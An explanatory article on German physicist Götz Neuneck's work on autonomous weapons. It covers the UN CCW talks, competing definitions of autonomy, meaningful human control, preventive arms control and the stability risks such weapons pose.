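# Götz Neuneck on Autonomous Weapons, Human Control and Arms Control

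## Neuneck's work and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Armed forces value their speed and their ability to keep fighting when a radio link fails. Critics doubt that machines can tell civilians from fighters, and fear that a crisis could escalate faster than people can stop it.

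Götz Neuneck is a German physicist in Hamburg who mainly researches nuclear arms control. He asks the same questions about autonomous weapons as he does about missiles or warheads, namely which of them states could agree to limit, at what stage, and how each side could check that the other complies. His most substantial known text on autonomous weapons is a 2017 study he wrote with three colleagues for the German parliament, the Bundestag.

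### From physics to arms control

Neuneck finished his physics degree in Düsseldorf in 1984 and joined a working group in Starnberg, near Munich, which the Max Planck Society ran under Horst Afheldt and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Von Weizsäcker, a physicist and philosopher, had been one of the nuclear scientists behind the Göttingen Declaration of 1957, which opposed nuclear arms for West Germany. Afheldt worked on conventional defences that would be of little use for attacking. Such plans involve asking whether a given weapon makes war more or less likely, which is also a central question in arms control research, the field Neuneck stayed in. He took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Hamburg and became a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) there. Its director was Egon Bahr, the Social Democrat who had designed much of West Germany's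 policy of détente.

IFSH's profile *Prof. Dr. Götz Neuneck* describes his research as technology assessment, in which he uses set criteria to judge how new military technologies, such as missiles, space and unmanned systems, would affect security, arms control and proliferation. He was the institute's deputy director and headed its research group on arms control and disarmament until 2019, according to Pugwash's page *Neuneck*. He has also sat in government delegations, testified at hearings and written reports for the Bundestag.

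Much of this work concerns nuclear weapons. IFSH lists him as coordinator of the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and American experts on the future of nuclear arms control. He also represents Germany in a working group of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, whose members study how inspectors could confirm that a state has given up warheads. IFSH also credits him with leading projects on the future of warfare, especially AI, autonomy and networking.

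As of mid-2026, Neuneck chairs the board of the Federation of German Scientists (VDW), according to VDW's *Veranstaltungsnewsletter Juni Juli 2026* (2026). The initiators of the Göttingen Declaration founded the federation in 1959 to press the question of scientists' responsibility to the public for the consequences of their research. He also chairs the council of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, an international movement in which scientists and diplomats meet informally, often from countries hostile to each other. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Neuneck (2025), in *Bericht des Pugwash Beauftragten 2023-2025*, calls the German Pugwash group and the federation's study group on European security and peace "identical"; the members meet online every month.

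### How autonomous weapons reached Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty is a framework whose separate protocols contain the limits, each covering one kind of weapon. States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, as they did in 1995 for lasers designed to blind.

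Decisions under the CCW need consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no state party objects. The reasoning is that limits on useful weapons achieve little unless the states that own those weapons accept them. Consensus assures the large military powers that smaller states cannot outvote them, and it helps to keep the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks. However, it also allows any one of them to block an agreement.

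Limiting autonomous weapons would require a large military sacrifice. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's course unit *Autonomy in weapons systems* contrasts them with blinding lasers, which it calls an exotic niche that states could give up with no perceived military loss. Many governments also thought landmines and cluster munitions were at least partly replaceable. Many armed forces, however, expect autonomy to change warfare as thoroughly as the combustion engine did when it replaced the horse. The political scientist Frank Sauer names a second obstacle in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). Diplomats are used to banning a type of device, but autonomy is a function that many weapons could have, so regulating it requires new diplomatic language.

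The subject nevertheless reached the disarmament agenda in Geneva quickly. A small network of scholars founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and held its first conference in Berlin the next year. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued the first military doctrine on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch, which had helped bring about earlier bans, then gathered other non-governmental organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By the consortium's account, the campaign's first aim was to get the issue onto the Geneva agenda, and it succeeded "with extraordinary swiftness" in 2014, when the CCW states held a first informal meeting of experts.

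Two more informal meetings followed. In December 2016 the treaty's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to all member states, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the CCW states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles from the group's work, among them that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. At the 2021 review conference, the states could not agree to open negotiations on a treaty. In 2023 they gave the group the more definite task of formulating, again by consensus, the elements of an instrument. They left open whether it would be legally binding and asked the group to report to the 2026 review conference.

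During 2024 and 2025 the group worked through a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised during the talks. The consortium sees real convergence in these years, with much less "talking past each other", and finds that the hard part is now finding the political will to adopt rules. Some governments were losing patience. Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a May 2025 discussion in which the Austrian ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter pressed for legally binding instruments by 2026.

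### Neuneck's record on autonomous weapons

Neuneck's known work on autonomous weapons is limited, and most of it is joint work. The Bundestag study has four authors. He and a colleague signed a journal editorial that touches on the issue, and he co-convened the Pugwash working group that took it up. His solo presentations in recent years deal mostly with nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine, with only a few lines on AI and drones.

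The working group met at a Pugwash conference in Istanbul in November 2013. Neuneck convened it with Gian Piero Siroli, a physicist who leads Pugwash's activities on cyber security. The group's heading was disarmament, conflict resolution and new weapons technology, according to its rapporteur (Rusek 2013). Participants discussed cyber warfare, whether states' actions in computer networks could be regulated, "killer robots", and what scientists can do to reduce the dangers of new technologies. The group met before the CCW states decided, later that month, to hold their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. A convener sets a subject for others to discuss, so the session is evidence of Neuneck's interest but does not show what he thought of a ban.

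Pugwash also published a video in which Neuneck explains how to cope with emerging technologies. *Disruptive Technologies and Strategic Stability*, Pugwash's list of its activities in this area, introduces the video with a remark on information and communication technology in the twenty-first century. The subject is again new technology in general. According to the same list, Jayantha Dhanapala, then president of Pugwash, took a more direct part in the Geneva talks by joining the delegation of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a CCW meeting of experts, but this is not evidence that Neuneck was a campaigner.

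#### The Bundestag study of 2017

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises members of parliament on the effects of new technology, commissioned the study by Alwardt, Hilgert, Neuneck and Polle. TAB's 2011 report on unmanned military systems had not concentrated on autonomous combat, so in March 2017 TAB invited bids for up to three expert studies. Its call for bids, *Autonome Waffensysteme*, divided the subject into technology, ethics, and security policy with arms control, and the Hamburg authors took the third topic.

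TAB asked them to describe the positions of the relevant states and other actors, identify current and planned arms control efforts, analyse what an international agreement would require, and sketch what Germany could do. The call allowed three to four person-months, with work to start in July and the text due by 30 October. That was enough time for a careful review of documents and arguments, but not for much original research. Everyone working on the three studies had to begin by agreeing on a common working definition of an autonomous weapon.

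The call also shows what TAB already had in mind. Its examples were all dangers. TAB wrote that governments might decide on war more easily if machines replaced soldiers, that technical faults and very short reaction times could drive a crisis out of control, and that many actors, including non-state ones, might join an arms race. TAB mentioned the military advantages elsewhere in the call, as background: autonomous systems keep working after a communication link breaks, react faster, and spare the lives of one's own troops. This matters for reading the study because the commission itself pointed the authors towards instability, although that does not mean they were wrong to find it.

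Political conditions favoured limits. TAB noted that the governing parties had committed in their coalition agreement to outlawing such weapons. More than 20,000 people, including many AI researchers, had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. But parliament lacked an account of how a limit could work.

Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl, the two TAB researchers listed as contacts in the call, wrote the office's 2020 final report. They drew on the Hamburg study for security policy and arms control, and combined it with material on technology, ethics and law. The conclusions are Grünwald and Kehl's. Points they credit to the study can be attributed to Neuneck as one of its four authors, but his view on points that go beyond it is not on record.

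#### The journal issue of 2018

A year after the study, Neuneck was guest editor of an issue of *S+F*, a German journal of peace research and security policy, on the prospects for non-nuclear arms control. He wrote the editorial with Patricia Schneider, the journal's managing editor. Neuneck and Schneider (2018), in *Chancen für neue nicht-nukleare Rüstungskontrolle?*, trace modern arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and name transparency, risk reduction and verified disarmament as its core. Their main example of success is the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, under which states destroyed more than 70,000 heavy weapons. They also recall the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which non-governmental organisations pushed through with wide international support. Both bans were agreed outside the CCW, which requires consensus, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous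 weapons often cite them as a precedent.

The editors mainly report two contributors' findings on autonomous weapons. Christian Alwardt and Johanna Polle, who had both worked on the Bundestag study, wrote the issue's article on the subject, *International Efforts of Arms Control for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018). According to the editors' summary, fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist, which makes them especially hard to describe and limit. Alwardt and Polle judge the existing tools of conventional arms control inadequate and want new ones, for instance for products with both civilian and military uses. They also want technology and security to receive more attention in a debate that had been largely about diplomacy and law. The argument is theirs, though it is close to Neuneck's own way of working and he chose to print it. His biographical note in the same issue lists his current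 fields as nuclear arms control, verification, missile defence, space, cyber security and emerging technology, but does not name autonomous weapons.

#### Lectures and conferences since 2025

In January 2025 Neuneck lectured at the University of Wuppertal on the changing world order, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the nuclear arms race. His slides (Neuneck 2025) mention AI once, alongside quantum technology, as a technology that states increasingly use as an instrument of power. On a page about drones, he notes that both sides in Ukraine use them on a massive scale. He describes the Iranian Shahed 136, which Russia has used since autumn 2022, as a swarming, "part-autonomous" weapon that is hardened against electronic jamming. A drone that flies to coordinates someone entered before launch does not choose its target, so a weapon can be part-autonomous in this sense and still fall outside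 the Geneva debate.

At Wuppertal, Neuneck proposed a negotiated and verifiable ban on new delivery systems with nuclear warheads, including unmanned combat aircraft, strategic cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons. The ban would cover unmanned aircraft only if they carried nuclear weapons, whether or not a person piloted them remotely, so a conventionally armed aircraft that picks its own targets would remain legal.

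The federation made AI the theme of its annual conference in Berlin on 13 and 14 November 2025. Neuneck led the project, and two of the federation's study groups organised the conference with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats. VDW's *Newsletter 3/2025* (2025) announced speakers from diplomacy, computer science and the armed forces, including the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane and Brigadier General Volker Pötzsch. The project summary in the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Knowledge Transfer on Peace and Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the consequences of AI for peace and security get too little discussion. It then discusses how Germany can become more resilient and how politicians can make better use of scientific advice. Its only arms control term is confidence-building, and it makes no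 proposal on autonomous weapons. Its emphasis is very different from that of the 2017 commission, which asked what states could agree to limit.

Elsewhere in these years Neuneck kept to nuclear matters while others spoke on AI. VDW's *Pugwash Jahresbericht 2024* (2025) records that he chaired a meeting in Vienna on reducing nuclear risks in September 2024. In July 2025 he spoke on the nuclear threat at a Berlin symposium for the seventieth anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto against nuclear war, where the computer scientist Karl Hans Bläsius covered AI and nuclear weapons. At the Pugwash conference in Hiroshima that November, Neuneck chaired the session on nuclear reductions, while a separate working group took up emerging technologies. According to Ibbotson and Bordin's *Working Group 6 Report* (2025), that group's subjects included AI in connection with nuclear weapons, as well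 as quantum technology, space, and chemical and biological arms.

His most recent publication is a policy brief for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, published in June 2026 with Lucian Bumeder, Tobias Fella and others. IFSH lists it under the title *AI, space, nuclear risks and arms control*. It is about where Europe and China could cooperate.

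## What counts as an autonomous weapon and as human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition. Part of the difficulty is technical, because how much a weapon can do alone depends on its surroundings as well as its design. A missile that reliably finds a warship on the open sea may fail to find a tank in a town full of buses and walls. It also depends on how the crew work with the weapon, for instance whether they approve each attack or only watch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology scores unmanned systems from 0 (remote control) to 10 (full autonomy) by how complex the mission is, how difficult the surroundings are, and how people and machine interact. In 2012, however, an advisory board to the US Defense Department found such scales unhelpful and in part counterproductive, because they focus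 on the machine rather than on how people and machines carry out a mission together.

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag places "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" on a continuum of increasing complexity and considers it hardly possible to draw a clear line between them. Definitions of autonomy range from acting without constant human monitoring, which would include a landmine that simply explodes under a certain weight, to Immanuel Kant's capacity for moral judgement, which no existing weapon comes close to having. Most proposals lie somewhere in between. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, distinguished automatic systems, which work in a structured and predictable environment, from autonomous ones, which can also work in an open and changing one. The British defence ministry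 based its distinction on predictability. In its view, people can foresee what an autonomous aircraft will do in general, but perhaps not each single action.

The rest of the difficulty is political. Diplomats often assume that a treaty would regulate or ban whatever the definition covers, so each government has a reason to leave its own weapons out. Britain reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No such weapon existed, so the government could truthfully declare that it neither had nor was developing any. Grünwald and Kehl, who wrote the 2020 report for the Bundestag, think this is meant to exempt existing missiles that recognise tanks and guns that shoot down incoming shells. In 2016 France's definition required "a total absence of human supervision", without even a radio link to the chain of command. France conceded that such a weapon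 would be militarily useless, so it would lose nothing of military value by promising to forgo it.

Some armed forces avoid the term. Alwardt and Polle (2018) suspect that governments do this to escape criticism from a public that rejects "killer robots". Supporters of a ban also choose their words carefully. In the foreword to *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, the Heinrich Böll Foundation calls for a prohibition on "all future weapons" that select targets and complete their mission without further human intervention. Because it is limited to future weapons, this ban would not cover those that armies already own.

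### The definitions applied to three weapons

Three existing weapons show how far the definitions diverge. Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been in service for many years, flies over an area, searches for radar signals that match stored patterns, and dives into the source with its warhead. MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases at close range, detects incoming rockets and shells and fires on them automatically while an operator watches. With a remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper, a person gives the order to attack over a data link.

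The US Defense Department's 2012 doctrine defines autonomous weapons in a way that others have referred to ever since. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override. A weapon is only semi-autonomous if it engages single targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. By this definition, MANTIS is an autonomous weapon under human supervision, and the Reaper is not autonomous. Harpy could be either. Nobody picks the particular radar it destroys, which makes it autonomous, but someone chooses the type of radar before launch, and a government could call that a specific group of targets.

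Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud, who wrote the technology study for the Bundestag project, concluded from such cases that the distinction has no real meaning. They found it hard to name any military robotics project that they could call autonomous but not also semi-autonomous. The department also did not specify who counts as the operator. A programmer who selects the images used to train a system to recognise targets also influences what it will attack.

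Grünwald and Kehl loosely described an autonomous weapon as one that carries out missions by itself, under weak or no human control, and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. None of the three weapons meets this description. Harpy, for example, has little computing power and follows a fairly rigid programme. In 2020, Grünwald and Kehl knew of no weapon that met the description. It was good enough for their assessment of how future weapons might affect security, but negotiators would find it harder to use because they would have to agree on what "weak" and "complex" mean.

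In June 2014, a month after the first Geneva meeting, Neuneck's research group at IFSH published a working paper by Fabian Wegmann that names Neuneck only as the group's contact. *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme* (Wegmann 2014) compares four ways of grading autonomy. The best known, from Human Rights Watch, classifies weapons by whether a person is "in the loop" and orders each attack, "on the loop" and able to override the weapon, or "out of the loop". Wegmann counted a weapon as autonomous only if the whole system clearly belonged in the last group, and he found none that did. The other scales gave differing grades. On a scale by US Army advisers, MANTIS probably reaches level 4 out of 10, at which the machine can make simple decisions. On a civilian scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, it reaches level 6 out of 10, at which a person has a limited time to veto an action before the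 computer carries it out.

| Weapon | US Defense Department (2012) | Grünwald and Kehl (2020) | Wegmann (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on what counts as a chosen group of targets | Not autonomous | Automatic, person on the loop |
| MANTIS | Autonomous, under human supervision | Not autonomous | Automatic, person nominally on the loop |
| Remotely piloted drone | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Person in the loop |

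Wegmann accepted that the operator of MANTIS has so little time to intervene that the person is in practice out of the loop. By the Human Rights Watch grouping alone, that would make MANTIS autonomous. He still called it automatic, because it reacts in pre-programmed ways and works in fairly simple surroundings. He therefore applied two tests, one for the person's part in the attack and one for the machine's capacity to make decisions. The US definition requires only the first. His treatment of Harpy is less convincing, because he put it among the weapons that a person supervises but also described it as "fire and forget".

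The experts agree about what Harpy and MANTIS can do, but disagree about whether a simple machine that chooses its own targets should be called an autonomous weapon. The distinction makes no difference to a soldier at the targeted radar station, and a simple machine can also misidentify its target. This is a good reason to prefer the US wording, which covers simple weapons as well as sophisticated ones. But it also covers defences that many armies consider indispensable, and those armies would resist any ban that used it.

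Alwardt and Polle began from the US wording. Harpy seems to fit that wording, which is hard to reconcile with their view that no fully autonomous weapons existed. They concluded that states might never agree on a definition and suggested that governments instead group weapons by their technical capabilities, their intended surroundings, and the control people retain. Harpy would then have narrow capabilities, targets that are easy to recognise, and almost no human control after launch. A remotely piloted drone over a city would have demanding surroundings but close human control. Governments could update these profiles as technology advances, whereas a fixed definition soon becomes outdated. The profiles would also give lawyers something concrete to review. States would still have to decide which profiles to forbid.

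In *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?*, an interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, Sauer (2021) notes that experts still take competing approaches to defining autonomous weapons. Some try to separate "new" autonomous weapons from "old" automatic ones as a category. Others treat autonomy as a function and regard selecting and attacking targets as the critical tasks, with navigation or take-off mattering much less.

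### Three conditions for meaningful human control

The Geneva talks turned increasingly to what people must do, because describing the weapons themselves had led to no agreement. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, call human control the central element that separates remotely piloted weapons from autonomous ones. They found fairly broad agreement that people must keep a decisive role in killing, but no clarity about what this requires in practice, and they give that lack of clarity as one reason the talks stalled.

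The British organisation Article 36 coined the most widely used term, "meaningful human control", and in 2013 set out three minimum conditions for each individual attack. The operator and the attack's planners need adequate information about what else is in the target area, why the system has proposed this object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do immediately and in the longer term. A person must take an active step to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be answerable for the outcome.

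A person can be "in the loop" and fail these conditions. In the extreme case, an operator presses a button whenever a light signals that the system has given priority to an attack. The operator takes an active step but knows nothing about the target and can exercise no judgement, so holding this person responsible would be unfair and useless. Real systems resemble this case to varying degrees. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes weapons that suggest several targets for a person to choose from, weapons that pick one and wait for approval, and weapons that attack unless someone objects. Only the last type breaks the rule on active steps, but an operator who repeatedly approves targets chosen by a machine may know as little about them as the operator who responds to a light.

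It is also unclear which loop people mean. The Dutch government argued in 2016 that it is enough for humans to supervise the "wider loop", in which commanders set war aims, plan missions, preselect targets and choose munitions before anyone fires. On this view, the final target selection and attack could run without any chance for a human to intervene. Article 36 asks for much more, because it ties control to the individual attack.

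### Twenty seconds to decide

Fast attacks strain the conditions most. Suppose a missile approaches a ship at 300 metres per second and the radar detects it 6 kilometres away. It will hit in 6,000 ÷ 300 = 20 seconds, but the crew do not have all of that time. If they must destroy the missile at least 1.5 kilometres out, they have 15 seconds. If the system takes 5 seconds to track and classify the object, and its shells need another 2 seconds to get there, 8 seconds remain for a person to decide. In general:

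time to decide = (detection distance − minimum safe distance) ÷ speed − time the machine needs

At 600 metres per second, the same assumptions leave 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 seconds. The figures are only illustrative, but Wegmann quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who also gives half a second for overriding a close-range defence system. More time would not fully solve another problem Wegmann cites from Singer, which is that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement.

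In 8 seconds an operator can perhaps check that no friendly aircraft is due in that part of the sky, but can't examine why the computer classified the object as a missile. The decisions that matter come earlier, when a commander switches the system on, chooses the sector, and sets which speeds and flight paths count as a threat. So a human makes an active decision and is answerable for it, but that decision is to activate the system, not to fire each shot.

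This is a serious objection to meaningful human control as a general rule. Strictly applied, the rule would outlaw defences that protect ships and bases, but if states count a half-second veto as control, they can accept almost anything. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reply that the kind of control should vary with the weapon and its use. On this view, supervision might be enough for a gun that fires only at shells falling on a base, where the surroundings are simple. A weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles in a town would need a person to approve each target, with time to look at it. The need for speed would therefore justify a lack of control only where the situation is simple enough for people to judge in advance. The reply seems right for MANTIS, but it means that rules must cover how armies use a device, because the same gun can serve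 defence or attack depending on where they place it.

The US Defense Department rejected the term "meaningful human control" and asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead. American diplomats argued in 2018 that no fixed level suits every case, and that less human involvement is sometimes better because a machine can be faster and more precise than a person. One of their examples was defence against incoming missiles, where the argument is strong because an operator with only a few seconds to act can contribute little and would delay the response.

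It is much weaker where the difficulty is reading people's behaviour. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag finds it hard to imagine how a wounded soldier could surrender to an autonomous weapon, which would have to interpret gestures, words and emotional signals. The American standard can also be interpreted broadly. Altmann and Gubrud point out that an order to destroy all enemy vehicles in an area might satisfy it, with no further human control once the weapon is under way.

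By 2018 the wording itself was under negotiation. The chair of the Geneva group listed four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns under discussion, enough for 192 different phrases. Alwardt and Polle report complaints that "meaningful human control" was too vague, but note that critics who preferred "appropriate human judgement" did not define their term any better.

### Germany's position in 2026

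Germany had long opposed weapons that take decisions over life and death away from people. In Geneva in 2018 it rejected systems that exclude the human factor "completely". Grünwald and Kehl saw a weakness in this wording, because a weapon with even minimal human oversight would fall outside it. In 2020 the government was firmer and told parliament that a person must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon.

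A looser German position came to light in September 2026. In *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the newsroom Correctiv, Eckert (2026) quotes the German armed forces' new AI concept, which distinguishes human control from "human interaction". The defence ministry confirmed that weapons may act on their own in certain circumstances, while the decision to use force remains with people. It said, for example, that once a person has authorised it, a ship's defence system could fight off missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. Another example was suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers, which could also take place without further human interaction. The ministry would not specify which steps of an attack a person must always take. According to Eckert, Germany also argued in Geneva that permanent direct human control is unnecessary.

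The ship is close to the 20-second case, although attack boats have crews and are harder to identify than missiles. The suppressive fire is more troubling because its targets are people on land, who may surrender or flee, and because civilians may enter the area after someone has authorised the fire. Whoever authorised it would then be answerable for an attack based on outdated information. Whether this still counts as meaningful human control depends largely on whether we treat the whole engagement as a single attack or each burst of fire as a new one. Germany has in effect moved towards the Dutch idea of the wider loop.

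### What Neuneck has said about human control

Neuneck has no known public statement on how much human control is enough or on the ministry's position. Grünwald and Kehl drew on the 2017 study for their arms control chapter, which discusses human control. But they take the three conditions directly from Article 36, so one can only guess whether Neuneck agrees with those conditions.

Neuneck's Wuppertal proposal to ban new nuclear delivery systems uses a different criterion, the warhead, so human control does not make these weapons acceptable.

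## Why limit these weapons early: preventive arms control and stability

Arms control mostly deals with weapons that armed forces already have, whereas preventive arms control starts sooner. In *Vorbeugende Rüstungskontrolle* (2000), Neuneck and Reinhard Mutz defined preventive arms control as measures that limit, interrupt or end the relevant research and development, or that prohibit military operations with the resulting weapons. A treaty of this kind could therefore let research continue but ban the use of the weapons it produces.

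Preventive arms control is hard to time. The political scientist Harald Müller observed in 1996 that military planners will not give up a project for the sake of arms control as long as they cannot fully judge what the new weapon could do. By the time they can judge it, they may have bought it, and other states may have begun to copy it.

In *Die Rolle der Naturwissenschaft*, Neuneck (2002) called on scientists to watch new military technology, analyse it, and work out limits and ways of verifying them. He wrote that researchers had already developed early-warning methods, but that governments paid little attention. His examples of new technology included flying devices no bigger than 15 centimetres for fighting in cities, but did not yet include machines that choose their own targets.

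### How an assessment works

By 2001 five German research groups had developed a common framework, and that year Neuneck and Christian Mölling published a dossier on methods and criteria. *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2026) divides such an assessment into four steps.

Scientists note that an autonomous weapon needs no radio link, so it can work under water and avoids the delay of up to several seconds in controlling a drone by satellite. Its software is so complex that it will inevitably contain errors, and nobody can foresee all their effects.

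Next they ask how armed forces would use the weapon, including in unusual ways, and what unintended damage it could do. Here Grünwald and Kehl cite a 2014 text by Neuneck, probably his chapter "Can the Use of Unmanned Systems Be Regulated?" in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Future of Arms Control*. He expected opponents to find cheap countermeasures, such as nets against small flying weapons, or inflatable dummies and heat sources that mislead sensors. He also warned that soldiers might have protective equipment against autonomous weapons while civilians had none, so more civilians could die.

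In the third step, researchers check whether the technology would undermine existing treaties or violate international humanitarian law, and whether it could serve weapons of mass destruction. They also consider whether it would destabilise a military situation, speed up an arms race or spread to other actors, and whether it would endanger people, the environment or society. If even one of these criteria raises concern, they look for possible limits and ways to verify them.

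Autonomous weapons cause concern on most of these points. However, almost any useful new weapon might spread or provoke a competitor, so the test is easy to fail. It helps identify candidates for limits but is less useful for deciding which of them deserve the political effort. Altmann ranks avoiding war, especially nuclear war, above the other aims of arms control, limiting damage and saving money. The most important question is therefore whether autonomous weapons would make war more likely.

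### Why obeying the law of war would not be enough

Even if autonomous weapons obeyed international humanitarian law perfectly, they could start fighting between two countries that neither government had decided on. For example, two navies in a dispute might send uncrewed boats to shadow each other. If one boat misread a movement and fired, and the others fired back, the two countries would be fighting even though every target was military and no civilian was harmed.

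The security argument is therefore separate from the legal one. As machines get better at telling civilians from fighters, the legal objection weakens, but the security problem could get worse because more armed forces would want the machines. The ethical objection differs from the security argument too. If letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, it does so even in a world with fewer wars, whereas the security argument depends on predictions that could be wrong.

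In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, written evidence for a Bundestag subcommittee, Altmann (2019) objected that the Geneva talks had concentrated on the law of war. He thought the risks of war, escalation and arms racing were at least as important. The other objections have not persuaded the large military powers, and security arguments may also have a better chance with them. But anyone who makes security arguments has to take those powers' own security interests seriously, and may have to accept some autonomous weapons.

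### How autonomous weapons could make war more likely

Grünwald and Kehl call the 2017 Hamburg study an essential basis for their chapter on security, so the chapter's general argument probably reflects what Neuneck and his co-authors thought. However, Grünwald and Kehl do not mark which of the chapter's points come from the study, and they cite other authors for several of them.

Governments may find it easier to use force when none of their own soldiers can die. A democratic government has to justify its casualties, and voters who see none may come to accept small wars as normal. Autonomous weapons could also benefit rulers who distrust their own troops, since soldiers have sometimes refused to attack their own people. In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, suggested that authoritarian regimes might prefer fully automated weapons for that reason.

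Remotely piloted drones already keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, which weakens this premise. According to Altmann, there is no military need for autonomy against opponents who cannot threaten such drones, and armed forces want it for fighting roughly equal enemies. But those enemies could still retaliate, and Grünwald and Kehl think the fear of retaliation would strongly discourage nuclear powers from even a limited attack on each other.

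Speed is a more convincing concern. If one side's weapons can act without a human decision, the other side loses engagements unless it automates too. The German army's development office speaks of fighting "at machine speed". Grünwald and Kehl also see a benefit, because computers that collect and evaluate information faster could give leaders more time to think. Both effects could occur at once, with a government getting a clearer picture of a crisis over several days while its forces at the front have only seconds to react.

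#### Two fleets at close range

Altmann describes two fleets of autonomous weapons that watch each other at close range during a crisis. A supersonic missile covers 5 kilometres in about 7 seconds, so each side would have to programme its weapons to react almost at once or risk losing them. A computer could misclassify a reflection of the sun as the flame of a missile launch and start the fighting by firing in response. A nuclear missile, by contrast, takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. When Soviet computers wrongly reported such an attack in September 1983, the officer Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm.

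Opposing armed forces can't test their software against each other beforehand, so nobody knows how the two systems would interact. Scharre, whom Grünwald and Kehl follow on this point, calls the possible result a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" that automated trading has caused on stock markets. Market regulators introduced an emergency stop, but no authority above states could order one in a military crisis.

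This premise depends on autonomy more directly than the others, because it requires weapons that fire without waiting for a person. The evidence for it is a plausible scenario and an analogy, since no known war has begun this way. A state could also instruct its weapons to hold fire until the enemy hits them. This would be easier to accept with uncrewed boats than with a crewed ship, because only equipment would be lost. But if the fleet made up much of a navy's strength, commanders would hesitate to risk it, and they couldn't be sure that the other side had given its weapons the same instruction.

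#### Striking first

Grünwald and Kehl imagine autonomous weapons that find missile silos or nuclear-armed submarines, stay near them unnoticed, and destroy them together on command. A state that feared this would have a reason to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. This scenario is the most speculative part of the argument, because the attacker would have to find nearly all of these weapons. A few surviving submarines could still retaliate. Even so, a well-founded suspicion alone might lead a nuclear power to put its forces on higher alert.

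Autonomous weapons could also carry nuclear warheads. Russia has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry one. Neuneck's Wuppertal proposal would presumably cover Poseidon but not a conventionally armed weapon that hunts nuclear submarines, although both could upset the nuclear balance.

#### Arms racing and spread

A well-founded suspicion that a rival has a superior autonomous weapon can be enough for a state to start its own programme. Grünwald and Kehl saw such an arms race beginning between the United States and China in increasingly automated uncrewed systems. In the western Pacific, China could use autonomous weapons to keep American aircraft carriers away, and the United States would probably use its own to preserve access.

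Leads in military technology have often been short. A chronology Neuneck printed in 2002 puts the first Soviet atomic bomb four years after the American one, and Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads five years after their American counterparts. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile first, in 1957, and the United States followed a year later. This suggests that a state that develops a new weapon should expect its rivals to acquire it soon.

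Whether this persuades a government depends on what it thinks of the race itself. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, compare two situations from game theory. The numbers show how a state ranks each outcome, with 3 the best:

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and the other does not | 3 | 3 |
| Neither arms | 2 | 1 |
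| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| The other arms and it does not | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would prefer that neither armed, but each is tempted to cheat. They can still cooperate if each can detect cheating in time to respond, which is easier because most weapons take a long time to develop. In a deadlock, both states would rather both arm than both hold back. Dickow and colleagues thought military robotics was in a deadlock, because the leading states looked mainly at its usefulness and gave too little thought to the dangers of an arms race. If so, better inspections alone wouldn't produce a treaty, because governments would first have to change their minds about whether an arms race makes them safer.

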